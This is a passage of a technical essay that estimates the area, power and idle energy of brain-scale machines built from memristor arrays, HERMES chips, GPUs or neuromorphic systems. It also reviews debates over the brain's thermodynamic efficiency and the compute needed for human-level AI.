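Larger chips are in development. In May 2026 TetraMem announced that a 22-nanometer chip made by TSMC had passed its first tests. Peddie (2026) reports in *TetraMem 12nm analog chip* that a 12-nanometer successor, the MLX300, should hold up to 64 million 4-bit weights. TetraMem had finished the design by October and aims for 50 to 80 TOPS/W. That would be 25 to 40 femtojoules per multiply-accumulate, just within the middle target's allowance if the figure covered the whole chip in normal use.

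### Language models and idle experts

Language models are much larger than the networks on these chips. GPT-3's 175 billion weights would need 274 square millimeters of ideal memory cells at 14 nanometers, according to *Enabling Energy-Efficient Deployment of Large Language Models on Memristor Crossbar* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2024). With the circuits around the arrays included, the model would need 2,777 chips of an older design called ISAAC, each holding about 63 million weights. The MLX300 is meant to hold almost exactly as many weights as one of those chips.

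Mixture-of-experts models suit this hardware better than most models do, because they need a lot of storage but relatively little computation for each token. In 2025, IBM researchers simulated them on an abstract design with stacked layers of analog memory and found that they fit it better than conventional models, which use every weight for every token. The researchers did not build the system, so the result depends on simulated energy and speed.

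Idle experts use almost no energy in their memristors, but their converters still take up space. Gao and Yang propose that several crossbars share one set of surrounding circuits. They simulated one of the 32 layers in a mixture-of-experts version of Meta's 7-billion-weight Llama 2. The layer's 16 experts need 1,536 crossbars, which would cover 975 square millimeters with HERMES's analog circuits and no sharing. Sharing, together with better scheduling, improved operations per second per square millimeter by up to 2.2 times.

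Larger groups of experts save more area, but two experts in a group are more likely to need the same converters at once. Pairs worked best when the crossbar took up 40% of the area, while groups of four became more attractive when it took up only 5%.

A brain-scale machine could share converters much more, with hundreds of arrays using one set in turn. In high-precision mode, HERMES can use each weight 1.9 million times a second, while the middle target needs only five uses a second. The extra sharing would bring the area per weight closer to the 3.9 square micrometers of the array alone. It wouldn't reduce the energy, because the number of conversions would stay the same.

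### Attention changes with every token

In a language model's attention layers, each token produces three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The model multiplies the new token's query by the keys of earlier tokens to score how relevant each one is, then adds up their values, weighted by those scores. The keys and values depend on the text, so the manufacturer can't store them in the crossbar in advance. Wang and colleagues explain that writing them into memristors as the model runs would take time and energy.

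The energy needed to write numbers to memristors may be acceptable for long texts. If each number uses two memristors and each memristor needs a dozen 6-picojoule pulses, writing a number takes 144 picojoules. Fetching an 8-bit number from HBM3e memory takes about 28 picojoules for every new token, so the memristors would have used less energy in total after six tokens, ignoring the converters' energy use.

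Writing time is a bigger obstacle, at least on HERMES. To limit the current on any one wire, the chip can write cells at the same time only if they lie on the same diagonal of the array. A key stored along one line has only one cell on each diagonal, so the chip would have to write its numbers one after another. At up to 30 rounds of writing and checking per cell, 256 numbers could take 7 milliseconds to write, compared with half a microsecond to read. Rewriting also wears out the memristors. If a model produced 100 tokens a second and kept the latest 1,000, it would overwrite each cell every ten seconds, and a memristor that lasts 10^6 cycles would fail in about four months.

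Many designs therefore use digital circuits for attention. Gao and Yang's design does this and keeps the keys and values in separate DRAM chips. In their simulation, storing the keys and values instead of recalculating them saved time but no energy, because moving data to and from the DRAM also uses energy.

*Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models* proposes storing keys and values as charge on small capacitors, which can be rewritten quickly without the wear that limits memristors. The output of one array goes to the next as a pulse of varying length, so the design needs no converter between them. In a simulated 28-nanometer layout, the circuits that produce these pulses take up 0.03 square millimeters per attention head (one of several attention calculations that run in parallel), compared with 1.28 square millimeters for the arrays.

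The capacitors are large, at about 19 square micrometers per cell, and their charge leaks away. In simulations, the model's predictions became noticeably worse if the cells lost more than about 0.1% of their charge per token. Stacking cells made from a different kind of transistor could reduce the area about tenfold. The design's estimated heat output is 37 watts per square centimeter, below the 45 that stacked memory can tolerate. Such an attention unit could work beside memristors that hold the model's fixed weights.

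### How to read a TOPS/W figure

Dividing 2 by a chip's TOPS/W figure gives its energy per multiply-accumulate in picojoules, provided the source counts a multiply-accumulate as two operations. NeuRRAM's 16 TOPS/W corresponds to 0.125 picojoules.

Comparisons between chips can depend heavily on the number of bits. One conventional-memory chip in Le Gallo and colleagues' comparison reaches 121 TOPS/W, but with 4-bit inputs and weights. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes four 4-bit multiplications, so its 8-bit equivalent is about 30 TOPS/W. The chip also has to fetch the weights of larger networks from outside. Claims about bits per memristor need similar care. *Multi-diseases detection with memristive system on chip* describes the MX100's memristors as 8-bit, while the memristors that SK hynix made for the newer chip reach little more than 2 bits of effective precision.

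Reported efficiency also depends on which circuits the figure includes. HERMES's 9.76 TOPS/W includes the arrays, input circuits and converters. The complete image-recognition layer reaches 0.93 TOPS/W in the same mode and 0.60 TOPS/W in the high-precision mode that produced the accuracy results. By comparison, Katti and colleagues list a peak of 5.65 TOPS/W for Nvidia's H100, a digital GPU. Wan and colleagues likewise note that NeuRRAM's efficiency figure leaves out the transfer of intermediate results and assumes that the network fills the whole array.

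Speed affects efficiency too. The SK hynix and TetraMem chip reaches 21.3 TOPS/W at 100 megahertz but only 11.9 TOPS/W at 400 megahertz, so a fair comparison needs efficiency and throughput figures from the same setting.

Brain-scale hardware would be idle most of the time, so the most misleading assumption about its energy use is that the chip is always busy. At five uses per weight per second, a HERMES core would do analog multiplication for only 2.6 microseconds of every second. It draws about 100 milliwatts when active. If it drew even 1% of that while idle, the idle power would add about 3,000 picojoules to each multiply-accumulate, nearly 4,000 times the 0.8 picojoules of the analog work itself. NeuRRAM can cut power to unused cores without losing their weights, and a brain-scale machine would have to do this for almost all of its circuits almost all of the time.

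## A worked estimate for a brain-scale machine

The middle target is a machine with 10^14 weights that performs 10^15 operations (5 × 10^14 multiply-accumulates) per second. A paper design could use bare memristors, a stacked array with corrections for variability, or copies of an existing chip. Each design also has a larger version with 10^15 weights that performs the same number of operations per second, so it uses each weight a tenth as often.

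### Bare devices at the densest packing

The most optimistic design counts only memristors and packs them as tightly as Pi and colleagues did in their 2-nanometer crossbar.

1. Each cell takes 12 × 12 = 144 square nanometers, so a square millimeter holds 6.94 billion cells.
2. At one cell per weight, the area is 10^14 / (6.94 × 10^9) = 14,400 square millimeters, or 144 square centimeters.
3. A 300-millimeter wafer has an area of 707 square centimeters, so the memristors would cover about a fifth of one wafer.
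4. At 4 femtojoules per read, the power is 5 × 10^14 × 4 × 10^-15 = 2 watts.

With 10^15 weights, the memristors would cover two wafers and still draw 2 watts.

This calculation combines figures from two different devices. The 4-femtojoule read belongs to a memristor of 10 microsiemens, while Pi and colleagues' cells conduct only 7 nanosiemens and store one bit. A 5-bit weight would therefore need five of their cells, which raises the total memristor area to 720 square centimeters, or about one wafer. Each cell would use up to 3.2 femtojoules per read, including the energy to charge the wires, so the memristors alone would draw about 8 watts, still less than the brain uses.

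### A stacked array with corrections

The estimate for the stacked design uses the middle correction factor of four memristors per weight. It assumes eight layers with cells 80 nanometers apart, because nobody has published a measured density for a stacked array that can multiply at this scale.

1. Each cell takes 80 × 80 = 6,400 square nanometers, so one layer holds 156 million cells per square millimeter and eight layers hold 1.25 billion.
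2. At four memristors per weight, a square millimeter holds 313 million weights.
3. The area is 10^14 / (3.13 × 10^8) = 320,000 square millimeters, or 0.32 square meters. That is about 4.5 wafers.
4. The reads take 4 × 4 = 16 femtojoules per multiply-accumulate, or 8 watts in total.
5. If the converters and other circuits around the arrays take 0.2 picojoules, as in HERMES's fast mode, they add 100 watts.

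With 10^15 weights, the area grows to 3.2 square meters, or 45 wafers. The calculation assumes that the converters fit under the stack, which is possible only if many arrays share them.

### Copies of an existing chip

IBM's HERMES chip holds 4,194,304 weights in 144 square millimeters.

1. The machine needs 10^14 / 4,194,304 = 23.8 million chips.
2. Together they cover 23.8 million × 144 square millimeters = 3,400 square meters, about half a soccer field.
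3. At 2.48 trillion operations per joule, a multiply-accumulate takes 0.81 picojoules, so the arrays and converters use about 400 watts. Counting the digital processing as well raises this to about 1.7 kilowatts.
4. If each chip draws 1 watt while idle, the idle power is 23.8 megawatts.

With 10^15 weights, the machine would need 238 million HERMES chips, which would cover 34,000 square meters and draw 238 megawatts. It would still fall short of the target's precision, because HERMES's weights are accurate to only 3 to 4 bits.

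| For 10^14 weights | Bare devices | Stacked array | HERMES chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights per mm² | 6.9 billion | 313 million | 29,000 |
| Chip area | 144 cm² | 0.32 m² | 3,400 m² |
| 300-mm wafers | 0.2 | 4.5 | 49,000 |
| Power for reads | 2 W | 8 W | at most 20 W |
| Power for reads and converters | not included | about 100 W | 400 W |
| Idle power at 1 W per 144 mm² | 100 W | 2.2 kW | 24 MW |

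The densities in this table differ by a factor of 240,000, while the power for reads differs by a factor of 10 at most. A laboratory device and a finished machine differ mostly in area, which also determines much of the idle power.

### Power for circuits that do nothing

A HERMES chip performs 16.1 trillion operations per second in high-precision mode, so 62 chips would meet the speed target. The machine needs the other 24 million chips only to store weights.

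The idle power of 1 watt per chip is an assumption, because Le Gallo and colleagues measured standby power but published it only as part of their totals. In their tests, a layer running on eight of the 64 cores averaged about 1 watt, including standby power, so the assumed figure is plausible but could be too high.

Trejo Pizzo argues that an idle memristor chip uses essentially nothing, because the weights need no refreshing and only leakage remains. This is true of the memristors, but to keep 24 million chips below 20 watts in total, each could draw only 0.8 microwatts. Chen and Indiveri estimate that a switched-off transistor leaks 40 picoamperes at 0.2 volts. With one such transistor per weight, 10^14 weights would leak 800 watts, so the machine would have to remove the voltage from idle arrays entirely.

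Some circuits are hard to turn off. *ReGate* (2025) proposes ways to cut power to unused parts of digital AI chips, but it keeps chip management, control logic and external connections powered. These account for 39 to 46% of the energy the chips use regardless of activity. If the same share applied to HERMES, it would still draw about 10 megawatts with everything else turned off. A brain-scale machine would need far more arrays per controller than HERMES has.

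Waking an array also takes energy. The target machine has 1.5 billion arrays of 256 × 256 weights, and using each one five times a second requires 7.6 billion wake-ups per second. Each nanojoule per wake-up therefore adds 7.6 watts. A full high-precision multiplication on a HERMES core takes 53 nanojoules, so a wake-up of a few nanojoules would add little by comparison.

### An estimate from 2013

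Hasler and Marr (2013), in *Finding a roadmap to achieve large neuromorphic hardware systems*, made a similar calculation for analog chips that store weights in flash-like transistors. They started from a 350-nanometer process that fits about eight neurons, with their synapses, on a square millimeter, and assumed that density would increase with the inverse square of the feature size. At 10 nanometers, a 4-square-centimeter chip would hold 3 million neurons, and a human cortex with 10^15 synapses would need 300,000 such chips.

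The proposed design stacks 30 chips in each package and puts 100 packages on each board, so the whole machine would fit on 100 boards. The chips would cost about $20 million. A digital version would need 10 to 20 million chips.

The 300,000 chips have a total area of 120 square meters, or 0.12 square micrometers per synapse. HERMES uses nearly 300 times as much area per weight, although its 14-nanometer technology is close to what Hasler and Marr assumed. Some of the difference arises because flash-like transistors are denser than HERMES's cells, but much of it comes from converters and digital circuits, which have not shrunk as fast as the estimate required.

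### Communication between arrays

With 256 rows per array, the target's 5 × 10^14 multiply-accumulates per second produce about 2 × 10^12 outputs per second, or 1.6 × 10^13 bits per second at 8 bits per output. Hasler's *Energy Constraints for Building Large-Scale Systems* uses the wire's capacitance and voltage to calculate the energy needed to send a bit. The table applies those figures to all the outputs.

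| Distance | Energy per bit | Power if every output travels this far |
|---|---|---|
| Across one chip | 0.12 pJ | 1.9 W |
| To a neighboring chip | 31.3 pJ | 490 W |
| Across a circuit board | 250 pJ | 3.9 kW |

If 90% of the outputs stay on their chip and the rest go to a neighboring one, communication uses about 51 watts, more than six times the stacked array's read power. Hasler assumes 2.5 volts for signals between chips, which is high by current standards. Close packaging like HBM3e's, at 3.44 picojoules per bit, could cut the energy of those signals to about a ninth.

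A machine that sends spikes needs fewer bits, because a spike is a single event rather than an 8-bit number. Hasler considers 10^12 spikes per second and finds that sending them all to neighboring chips would take about 30 watts. Looking up their destinations in a separate memory chip would take another 500 watts, since each lookup sends an 8-bit address out and another back. If signals that travel farther across a board were limited to 1 watt in total, only 0.05% of the spikes could travel that far. The brain faces a similar limit, and over 90% of the neurons in the cortex connect to others nearby.

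Keeping signals local would be difficult in the HERMES machine. Each chip holds only 64 arrays, and the full set of chips would cover half a soccer field, so many more signals would have to cross between chips and boards.

### Which inputs matter most

For the stacked array, the reads (8 watts), converters (100), communication (51) and idle circuits (2,200) add up to about 2.4 kilowatts. Eliminating 99% of the idle power would reduce the total to about 180 watts. In the table, only one input changes at a time, and the most influential inputs are near the top.

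| Input | Range | Total with full idle power | Total with 1% of idle power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 10^14 to 10^15 | 2.4 to 22 kW | 180 to 380 W |
| Operations per second | 10^13 to 10^17 | 2.2 to 18 kW | 24 W to 16 kW |
| Layers | 64 to 1 | 0.4 to 18 kW | 160 to 340 W |
| Memristors per weight | 2 to 18 | 1.3 to 10 kW | 170 to 290 W |
| Converters and digital processing, per multiply-accumulate | 0.05 to 3.3 pJ | 2.3 to 3.9 kW | 110 W to 1.7 kW |
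| Outputs that leave their chip | 1% to 100% | 2.3 to 2.8 kW | 140 to 620 W |
| Energy per memristor read | 0.4 to 40 fJ | 2.4 to 2.5 kW | 170 to 250 W |

With full idle power, the machine's total power depends mostly on how much chip area the weights need. Adding layers lowers the total because the machine then needs less silicon underneath. Once the designer has cut idle power, the total depends mostly on the number of operations, and then on the converters. Carlsmith's range for the brain's computation spans a factor of 10,000, and no improvement in memristors could compensate for an error of that size.

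The read energy has little effect in either column. Changing it a hundredfold moves the total by less than 50%, and a memristor that used no energy would save only 8 watts. Better memristors could still help indirectly if they were smaller, needed fewer copies per weight or worked with simpler converters.

### The same target on digital chips

Katti and colleagues list Nvidia's H100 GPU at 80 gigabytes of memory, 3,958 trillion operations per second and 700 watts. At 5 bits each, 10^14 weights occupy 62.5 terabytes, which would fill 781 of these GPUs. At full power they would draw about 550 kilowatts. With 10^15 weights, the machine would need 7,800 GPUs and 5.5 megawatts. The H100 dates from 2022, and newer GPUs have more memory, so the machine would need fewer of them.

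As with HERMES, the machine needs the chips for storage rather than speed, since a single H100 has about four times the required peak speed. The arithmetic would take 177 watts, and fetching every weight five times a second would take another 8.6 kilowatts at HBM3e's energy per bit. A machine serving one stream of input would therefore draw between 9 and 550 kilowatts, depending on how much less power its GPUs draw when mostly idle.

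If many users share the same weights, the 781 GPUs could in principle run about 3,000 copies of the network at once, at 177 watts per copy. Nvidia's peak speed assumes that half the weights are zero and that the chip can skip them, so 350 watts per copy is more realistic for an ordinary network. This is about twice the power of the stacked array with its idle circuits turned off, but the GPUs already exist.

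Katti and colleagues cite an energy floor of about 100 femtojoules per operation for conventional digital chips. At that level, 10^15 operations per second would take 100 watts, excluding memory. To run at the same speed on 20 watts, a machine could use only 20 femtojoules per operation, about a ninth of what the H100 uses at its peak. Digital efficiency has historically doubled every 1.57 years. That pace would close the gap with the H100 in five years, but Katti and colleagues expect progress to slow near the floor.

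Estimates of such floors depend on the precision of the arithmetic and have been too pessimistic before. In 2013 Hasler and Marr expected 8-bit digital arithmetic to stop improving at about 6 picojoules per multiply-accumulate. The H100 uses 0.7 picojoules with ordinary matrices, about a ninth of that limit, and 0.35 at its peak.

### The largest neuromorphic machines

Neuromorphic computers imitate the brain's use of spikes, but the largest ones store their weights in ordinary digital memory. Hala Point, built by Intel for Sandia National Laboratories, has 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, and draws up to 2,600 watts. Reaching 10^14 synapses would take 781 Hala Points, which would contain 900,000 chips and draw up to 2 megawatts.

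According to The Next Platform's *Sandia Pushes the Neuromorphic AI Envelope with Hala Point Supercomputer* (2024), one Hala Point can process 380 trillion synaptic operations per second. That is three quarters of the target's 5 × 10^14 multiply-accumulates per second, though Hala Point has only about a thousandth of the target's synapses.

Loihi 2 fits this many synapses on chips of 31 square millimeters, or 0.28 square micrometers per synapse. HERMES uses about 120 times as much area per weight, even though dense storage is supposed to be an advantage of memristors. But Intel's synapse count is a maximum and may assume fewer bits per synapse than HERMES stores.

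In 2025 Zhejiang University presented Wukong, also called Darwin Monkey, which has 15 servers with 64 Darwin 3 chips each. insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil ‘Brain-Like’ Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025) reports that it has more than 2 billion neurons and 100 billion synapses and typically draws 2,000 watts. A thousand of these machines would have 10^14 synapses and draw about 2 megawatts, the same as Hala Point scaled to that size.

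Zhejiang University describes Wukong's neuron count as close to a macaque's, but its neurons average only about 50 synapses each. A human brain with 86 billion neurons and 10^14 synapses averages about 1,200 per neuron. The number of synapses determines how much memory a machine needs, and Wukong has only 0.1% as many synapses as a human brain, although it has over 2% as many neurons.

*Sparxity brings sparse computing to Jülich* (Peddie, 2026) reports that a newer system, JUBIS, has 656,640 processor cores and runs at Germany's Jülich Supercomputing Centre. Its core count can't be converted into a number of synapses without knowing how much memory each core has for weights.

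Larger machines are still only planned. *Neuromorphic computing* (Dickman, 2025) describes a project involving Los Alamos National Laboratory to design a computer with as many neurons as the human cortex. It would fit in a two-square-meter box, run at least 250,000 times faster than a brain and use 10 kilowatts. If a brain performs the middle target's 5 × 10^14 multiply-accumulates per second, a machine running 250,000 times faster could use only 0.08 femtojoules for each, a fiftieth of the energy of a 4-femtojoule read. The article's concept drawing shows a billion synapses on each wafer, so 10^14 synapses would need 100,000 wafers, twice as many as the HERMES machine. To fit in the box, the computer would have to be far denser than the drawing shows.

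| Machine with 10^14 weights | Chips | Chip area | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| HERMES copies | 24 million | 3,400 m² | 24 MW |
| Hala Point copies | 900,000 | 28 m² | 2 MW |
| H100 GPUs | 781 | 0.64 m², without memory chips | 9 to 550 kW |
| Stacked memristor array | not built | 0.32 m² | 0.2 to 2.4 kW |

The stacked array has the lowest power, but it is the only machine in the table that relies on hardware nobody has made.

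### Errors in published comparisons

Many articles include a table comparing a new device with the brain, and the same calculations can check whether the comparison is fair. *Safety of self-assembled neuromorphic hardware* (Rager and Webster, 2023) compares the brain and an Nvidia A100 GPU with a nanowire network, a random mat of tiny wires whose junctions act as memristors. Its table gives the energy per FLOP as 10^-13 joules for the brain, 10^-14 for the nanowires and 10^-12 for the GPU.

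The brain's figure is its full 20 watts divided by its estimated computation, so it includes communication and the upkeep of cells. The nanowire figure is the energy of one input pulse divided by the number of junctions, assuming that each junction performs one FLOP per pulse. It leaves out the energy used by the circuits that produce the inputs and read the outputs. HERMES's fast mode uses about 10^-13 joules per operation, mostly in its converters. Adding similar circuits to the nanowires would erase their tenfold advantage over the brain.

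The brain's energy use per FLOP is also uncertain. A figure of 10^-13 joules per FLOP implies that the brain performs 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s. With Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, the brain would use 2 × 10^-14 joules per FLOP, only twice the nanowire figure.

The pulses can also change the junctions' conductance, so their energy can't be treated as the energy needed to read a fixed weight. Confusing write energy with read energy can make a memristor look much worse or much better than it is. For example, using a filament device's 6-picojoule write energy for every read in the bare-device estimate would raise the power from 2 watts to 3 kilowatts.

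The table also counts different things as "nodes", listing 86 billion neurons for the brain, 160 million junctions for the nanowire network and 54 billion transistors for the GPU. A junction is more like a synapse than a neuron. At the table's 7,000 connections per neuron, the brain has 6 × 10^14 synapses, about 4 million times the number of junctions in the nanowire network. The ratio of the listed node counts is only 540. At the listed density of 10^7 junctions per square millimeter, 10^14 junctions would cover 10 square meters, about 30 times the area of the stacked array.

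The table's entries are also inconsistent with one another. The table lists 10^16 signals per second per square millimeter for the nanowires. At 10^-14 joules each, those signals would produce 100 watts of heat per square millimeter, about 100 times what a chip can shed. The speed assumes a billion signals per second at each junction, but the energy comes from 10-millisecond pulses, and a junction could receive at most 100 of those per second. The activity listed for the brain is ten times the product of the density and firing rate above it.

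Rager and Webster explain their energy calculation in an appendix and expect a fairer comparison once someone measures nanowires with repeated pulses. They also acknowledge that nobody knows how to train such a network by adjusting its junctions alone, so the junctions can't yet serve as 10^14 separately chosen weights.

A comparison can also overstate the brain's efficiency by overestimating how much it computes. Hasler and Marr put the brain's efficiency at 30 million times that of 8-bit digital arithmetic, assuming that its neurons do work equivalent to 10^20 multiply-accumulates per second. If the brain instead does the middle target's 5 × 10^14, its advantage is only 150 times, given the same 20 watts and the same digital chip.

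## What hardware limits say about the compute needed for human-level AI

Measurements of memristors show how much energy an operation takes, but not how many operations human-level AI needs. That number depends on the AI's algorithms, and the brain's methods can be a poor guide to it. In his full report for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith gives the example of multiplying two 32-bit numbers. A computer does this in one FLOP, while a person doing it in their head uses a great many spikes and a fair amount of energy.

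People have tried to infer the compute needed for human-level AI from physics in two ways. Carlsmith's limit method uses the brain's power consumption to set an upper bound on that compute. Jacob Cannell argues that the brain already works close to physical limits, so hardware that matches it will have little room left to improve.

### The brain's power as a ceiling

At body temperature, Landauer's principle sets a minimum of about 3 × 10^-21 joules for erasing one bit. On 20 watts, the brain can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. A computer with the same power budget has a maximum speed of

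**FLOP/s = power / (kT ln 2 × bits erased per FLOP)**

The speeds in the table come from Carlsmith's summary for Open Philanthropy, and the middle column follows from them.

| Type of FLOP | Bits erased per FLOP | Maximum FLOP/s on 20 watts |
|---|---|---|
| Erases a single bit | 1 | 7 × 10^21 |
| Works on 8-bit numbers | about 8 | 10^21 |
| Uses a present-day digital multiplier | about 700 | 10^19 |

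These limits apply to computers that perform ordinary FLOPs. They cap the compute needed to match the brain only if the brain erases at least one bit (or eight, or 700, depending on the limit) for every FLOP needed to replace its work. Physics doesn't guarantee this, because a reversible computer could in theory carry out a calculation of any complexity while erasing almost nothing, provided it keeps enough information to run the calculation backward. If the brain worked this way, replacing it with ordinary hardware could take far more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

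Most of the experts Carlsmith asked thought this very unlikely. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020*, Riedel, a physicist, doubts that the brain's computation comes anywhere near Landauer's limit and notes that biological systems sometimes use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020*, Wolpert says that physicists in his field regard reversible computing as a non-starter. He also presumes that evolution has strongly favored thermodynamic efficiency in the brain, because the brain uses so much energy. Both could be right, since evolution can greatly improve the brain's efficiency and still leave it far from Landauer's limit.

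Carlsmith sorts the experts' reasons into two groups. The first concerns the brain's algorithm and how many bits it probably erases for each FLOP needed to copy it. The second concerns the energy that biological hardware gives off for each such FLOP. He finds the second group stronger, although it depends little on Landauer's principle. The limit method therefore combines a physical bound with a judgment about biology.

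It is also a very loose bound, since 10^21 FLOP/s is a million times the middle target. Jared Kaplan, a physicist who later co-founded Anthropic, compared it to using the world's population as an upper bound on the number of fraudulent votes in a US election. But in his 2020 conversation with Open Philanthropy, he found such bounds useful against the view that nobody has any idea how much the brain computes. They count against the idea that matching human abilities requires simulating molecules, which could take 10^25 FLOP/s or more according to the 2008 roadmap for brain emulation. An emulation might still need that much, because simulating a physical process can take far more computation than the process performs. For example, simulating a jar of gas takes computation even though the gas does no arithmetic.

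Landauer's limit is too low to matter to hardware designers, because a machine that met the middle target on 20 watts would still use almost seven million times that minimum energy for each operation.

### Cannell's argument

Cannell (2022), in *Brain Efficiency*, claims that the practical limits are much tighter than Landauer's. He measures energy in electronvolts (eV). One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains by crossing 1 volt, or 1.6 × 10^-19 joules. The argument runs as follows:

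1. Each time a spike reaches a synapse, the synapse does the work of roughly one analog multiplication. The brain performs 10^14 to 10^15 of these per second.
2. An analog multiplication represents numbers by amounts of charge, and random errors blur those amounts. Multiplying with 8-bit precision takes about 100,000 charge carriers (electrons or ions).
3. At just under 0.1 eV per carrier, one multiplication takes about 10^-15 joules, so the whole brain needs at least 0.1 to 1 watt for its synapses.
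4. Sending a bit reliably along a wire takes about 1 eV per nanometer. The brain has roughly a billion meters of axons and dendrites, the fibers that carry its signals. At an average of 10 bits per second, they need about 1 watt.
5. The brain uses about 10 watts by Cannell's figure, so it is within a factor of ten or so of the limit for a computer of its size.

Cannell wrote partly in reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who had estimated that the brain is about a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit allows. If Yudkowsky is right, chips could become a million times more efficient after AI has caught up with the brain. That would take about two decades at the usual pace, but an AI that designed its own chips might do it much faster. If Cannell is right, AI would reach the brain's level only when conventional chips were close to their physical limits, and better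 hardware could contribute little to a sudden leap beyond it.

The wire estimate agrees well with existing hardware. Moving a bit 3 centimeters from memory to a GPU takes 3 picojoules by Cannell's rounded figure of 10^-19 joules per nanometer, and HBM3e memory uses 3.44 picojoules per bit.

### Do 8 bits take 100,000 carriers?

Cannell treats each carrier as a separate event with about a 6% chance of error, which is his estimate of the error rate at the brain's voltage of about 0.07 volts. The error in the total then grows as the square root of the number of carriers, so N carriers give about ½ log₂(N) bits of precision. Eight bits therefore require 2^16 carriers, or about 65,000, which he rounds up.

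The thermal-noise formula gives almost the same answer. For a single device, the minimum energy is 4kT times the square of the signal-to-noise ratio. With 256 levels this comes to 1.1 femtojoules, or about 6,800 eV. At 0.07 volts, that is 97,000 electrons.

So the claim holds for one 8-bit analog multiplication. For the brain, that depends on whether each synapse has to deliver an 8-bit result. The table gives the thermal-noise formula's results for 10^15 multiplications per second at 0.07 volts.

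| Precision needed | Carriers per multiplication | Minimum power |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits for each product | 97,000 | 1.1 W |
| 5 bits for each product | 1,500 | 17 mW |
| 8 bits for the sum of 1,000 positive products | 97 | 1.1 mW |

The last row is relevant because a neuron responds to the combined effect of many synapses, but inputs that cancel one another raise the requirement back toward the value in the first row.

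The study of synapse sizes that Carlsmith cites found about 4.7 bits per synapse, which is closer to the second row. Cannell agrees that most synapses are less precise than 8 bits, but replies that precision varies widely and each extra bit greatly increases the energy needed, so a minority of very precise synapses would account for most of the total energy. He also cites research showing that neural networks need about 5 to 8 bits per weight while they learn, and fewer once they are trained.

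He also points out that about 100,000 ions cross the receiving cell's membrane when a typical synapse transmits a signal, which matches the calculation. This is weaker support, because a wasteful synapse would also use many ions, so the number the brain uses doesn't establish how many the job requires.

### Digital multiplication and reversible computing

DaemonicSigil (2023), in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, objects that a computer doesn't have to multiply with analog signals. A digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers has to erase at most 16 bits, and erasing 16 bits takes at least 0.32 eV. That minimum is about 19,000 times less than the 6,000 eV that Cannell's method implies.

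Cannell answers that a reliable bit needs about 1 eV, some 50 times Landauer's minimum, and that a digital multiplier contains many switches and wires. DaemonicSigil accepts that a reliable bit must hold this much energy but points out that a circuit could recover most of it when erasing the bit. Cannell calls this a form of reversible computing, which almost nobody is developing. He later agreed that he should describe his limit as applying to "conventional computation".

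With that qualification, the disagreement is mostly about engineering. No one has built a practical computer that recovers energy this way, but no law of physics prevents it. Present chips could also improve a lot before reaching either limit. At its peak, the H100 uses about 350 femtojoules per multiply-accumulate, over 300 times Cannell's figure for the multiplication itself. If the brain runs at the middle target's speed on 20 watts, it uses 40 femtojoules per multiply-accumulate, including wiring.

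### The dispute over wires

The wire model fared worse. In 2023 a contest offered prizes for technical checks of Cannell's work and drew more than 100 comments. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* describes the main objections, several of them from Steven Byrnes.

Cannell treats a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometer long, each of which uses energy to copy a bit from its neighbor. Byrnes replies that engineers can predict everything about a wire's electrical behavior from its resistance, capacitance and inductance. His example is a wire 100 micrometers long whose voltage rises over a tenth of a nanosecond. The signal travels so fast that the voltage rises along the whole wire together, so the tiles never hold different bits and have nothing to copy from each other.

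Another entrant found a counterexample in a coaxial cable catalog. If a 1-watt signal at 5 gigahertz enters 100 meters of the cable, about 0.9 watts is lost as heat. The remaining signal could still, in theory, carry 160 billion bits per second. The loss is therefore about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimeter, compared with Cannell's lowest figure of 10 for a wire.

The cable is far too thick for a chip, and the entrant agreed that real chip wires use 10 to 100 femtojoules per millimeter for practical reasons. Capacitance explains why Cannell's model fits these wires so well. Charging a typical wire to 1 volt takes about 65 femtojoules per millimeter, close to the 100 in his model. But that energy depends on the square of the voltage, so at 0.1 volts it falls to 0.65 femtojoules per millimeter, while under his model it falls only to 10. Designers who can make circuits work at lower voltages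 can therefore save much more energy than would be possible under Cannell's limit.

The contest's judge had once given a talk in support of Cannell's view and came away "much more skeptical", though he still found many of the points about design trade-offs sensible. A commenter on the *Award Ceremony* post points out that Carlsmith estimated the computation needed to model the brain well enough to match its abilities, not the computation the brain performs, so dividing his estimates by the brain's power use doesn't give its true efficiency.

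### What the electricity is worth

Even if Cannell were right about every limit, a useful machine could use more power than the brain. Electricity for a machine using 1,000 times the brain's power would cost only about $2 an hour, so one commenter in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* saw no need to settle the argument about wires.

Cannell largely agrees. He estimated in 2022 that about 1,000 GPUs could hold one brain-sized network and run 1,000 copies of it at once, using about 1 kilowatt per copy. Power and cooling would cost roughly $2,000 a year per copy. Renting the hardware would cost $5,000 to $20,000, so he expected little advantage over low-paid workers at first and perhaps a tenfold advantage over programmers and researchers.

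He also thought the world could support billions of such copies without dramatically increasing its power production. That seems optimistic, since one billion copies at 1 kilowatt each would use a terawatt, a little under a third of the electricity the world now generates. Hardware efficiency therefore affects how many human-level machines the world can run much more than it affects whether anyone can run the first one.

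### Could other algorithms need less?

Byrnes also questions whether better chips would cause a sudden leap in ability. He expects the earliest capable AI to run on large, inefficient banks of GPUs and then to improve through better code, more training or more hardware, all of which are faster than designing and manufacturing better chips.

He adds that an AI might use algorithms that brains can't. Neurons are so slow that the brain has to do most tasks in a few steps, with many cells working in parallel. A program that took 1,000 quick steps in sequence might need far fewer operations in total, but evolution could not have found it. Similarly, a computer can look up the sine of an angle in a huge table or calculate it from a short formula, which takes longer but needs almost no memory.

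Cannell replies that moving data takes so much energy that parallel methods with local memory usually work better. He also cites the similar solutions that evolution and deep learning found for vision. This is decent evidence that those solutions are good for vision, but people modeled some features of neural networks on the brain, so the two searches were not independent. Cannell calls his case for the brain's software "softer and less quantitative" than the one for its hardware.

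### The 2011 forecast

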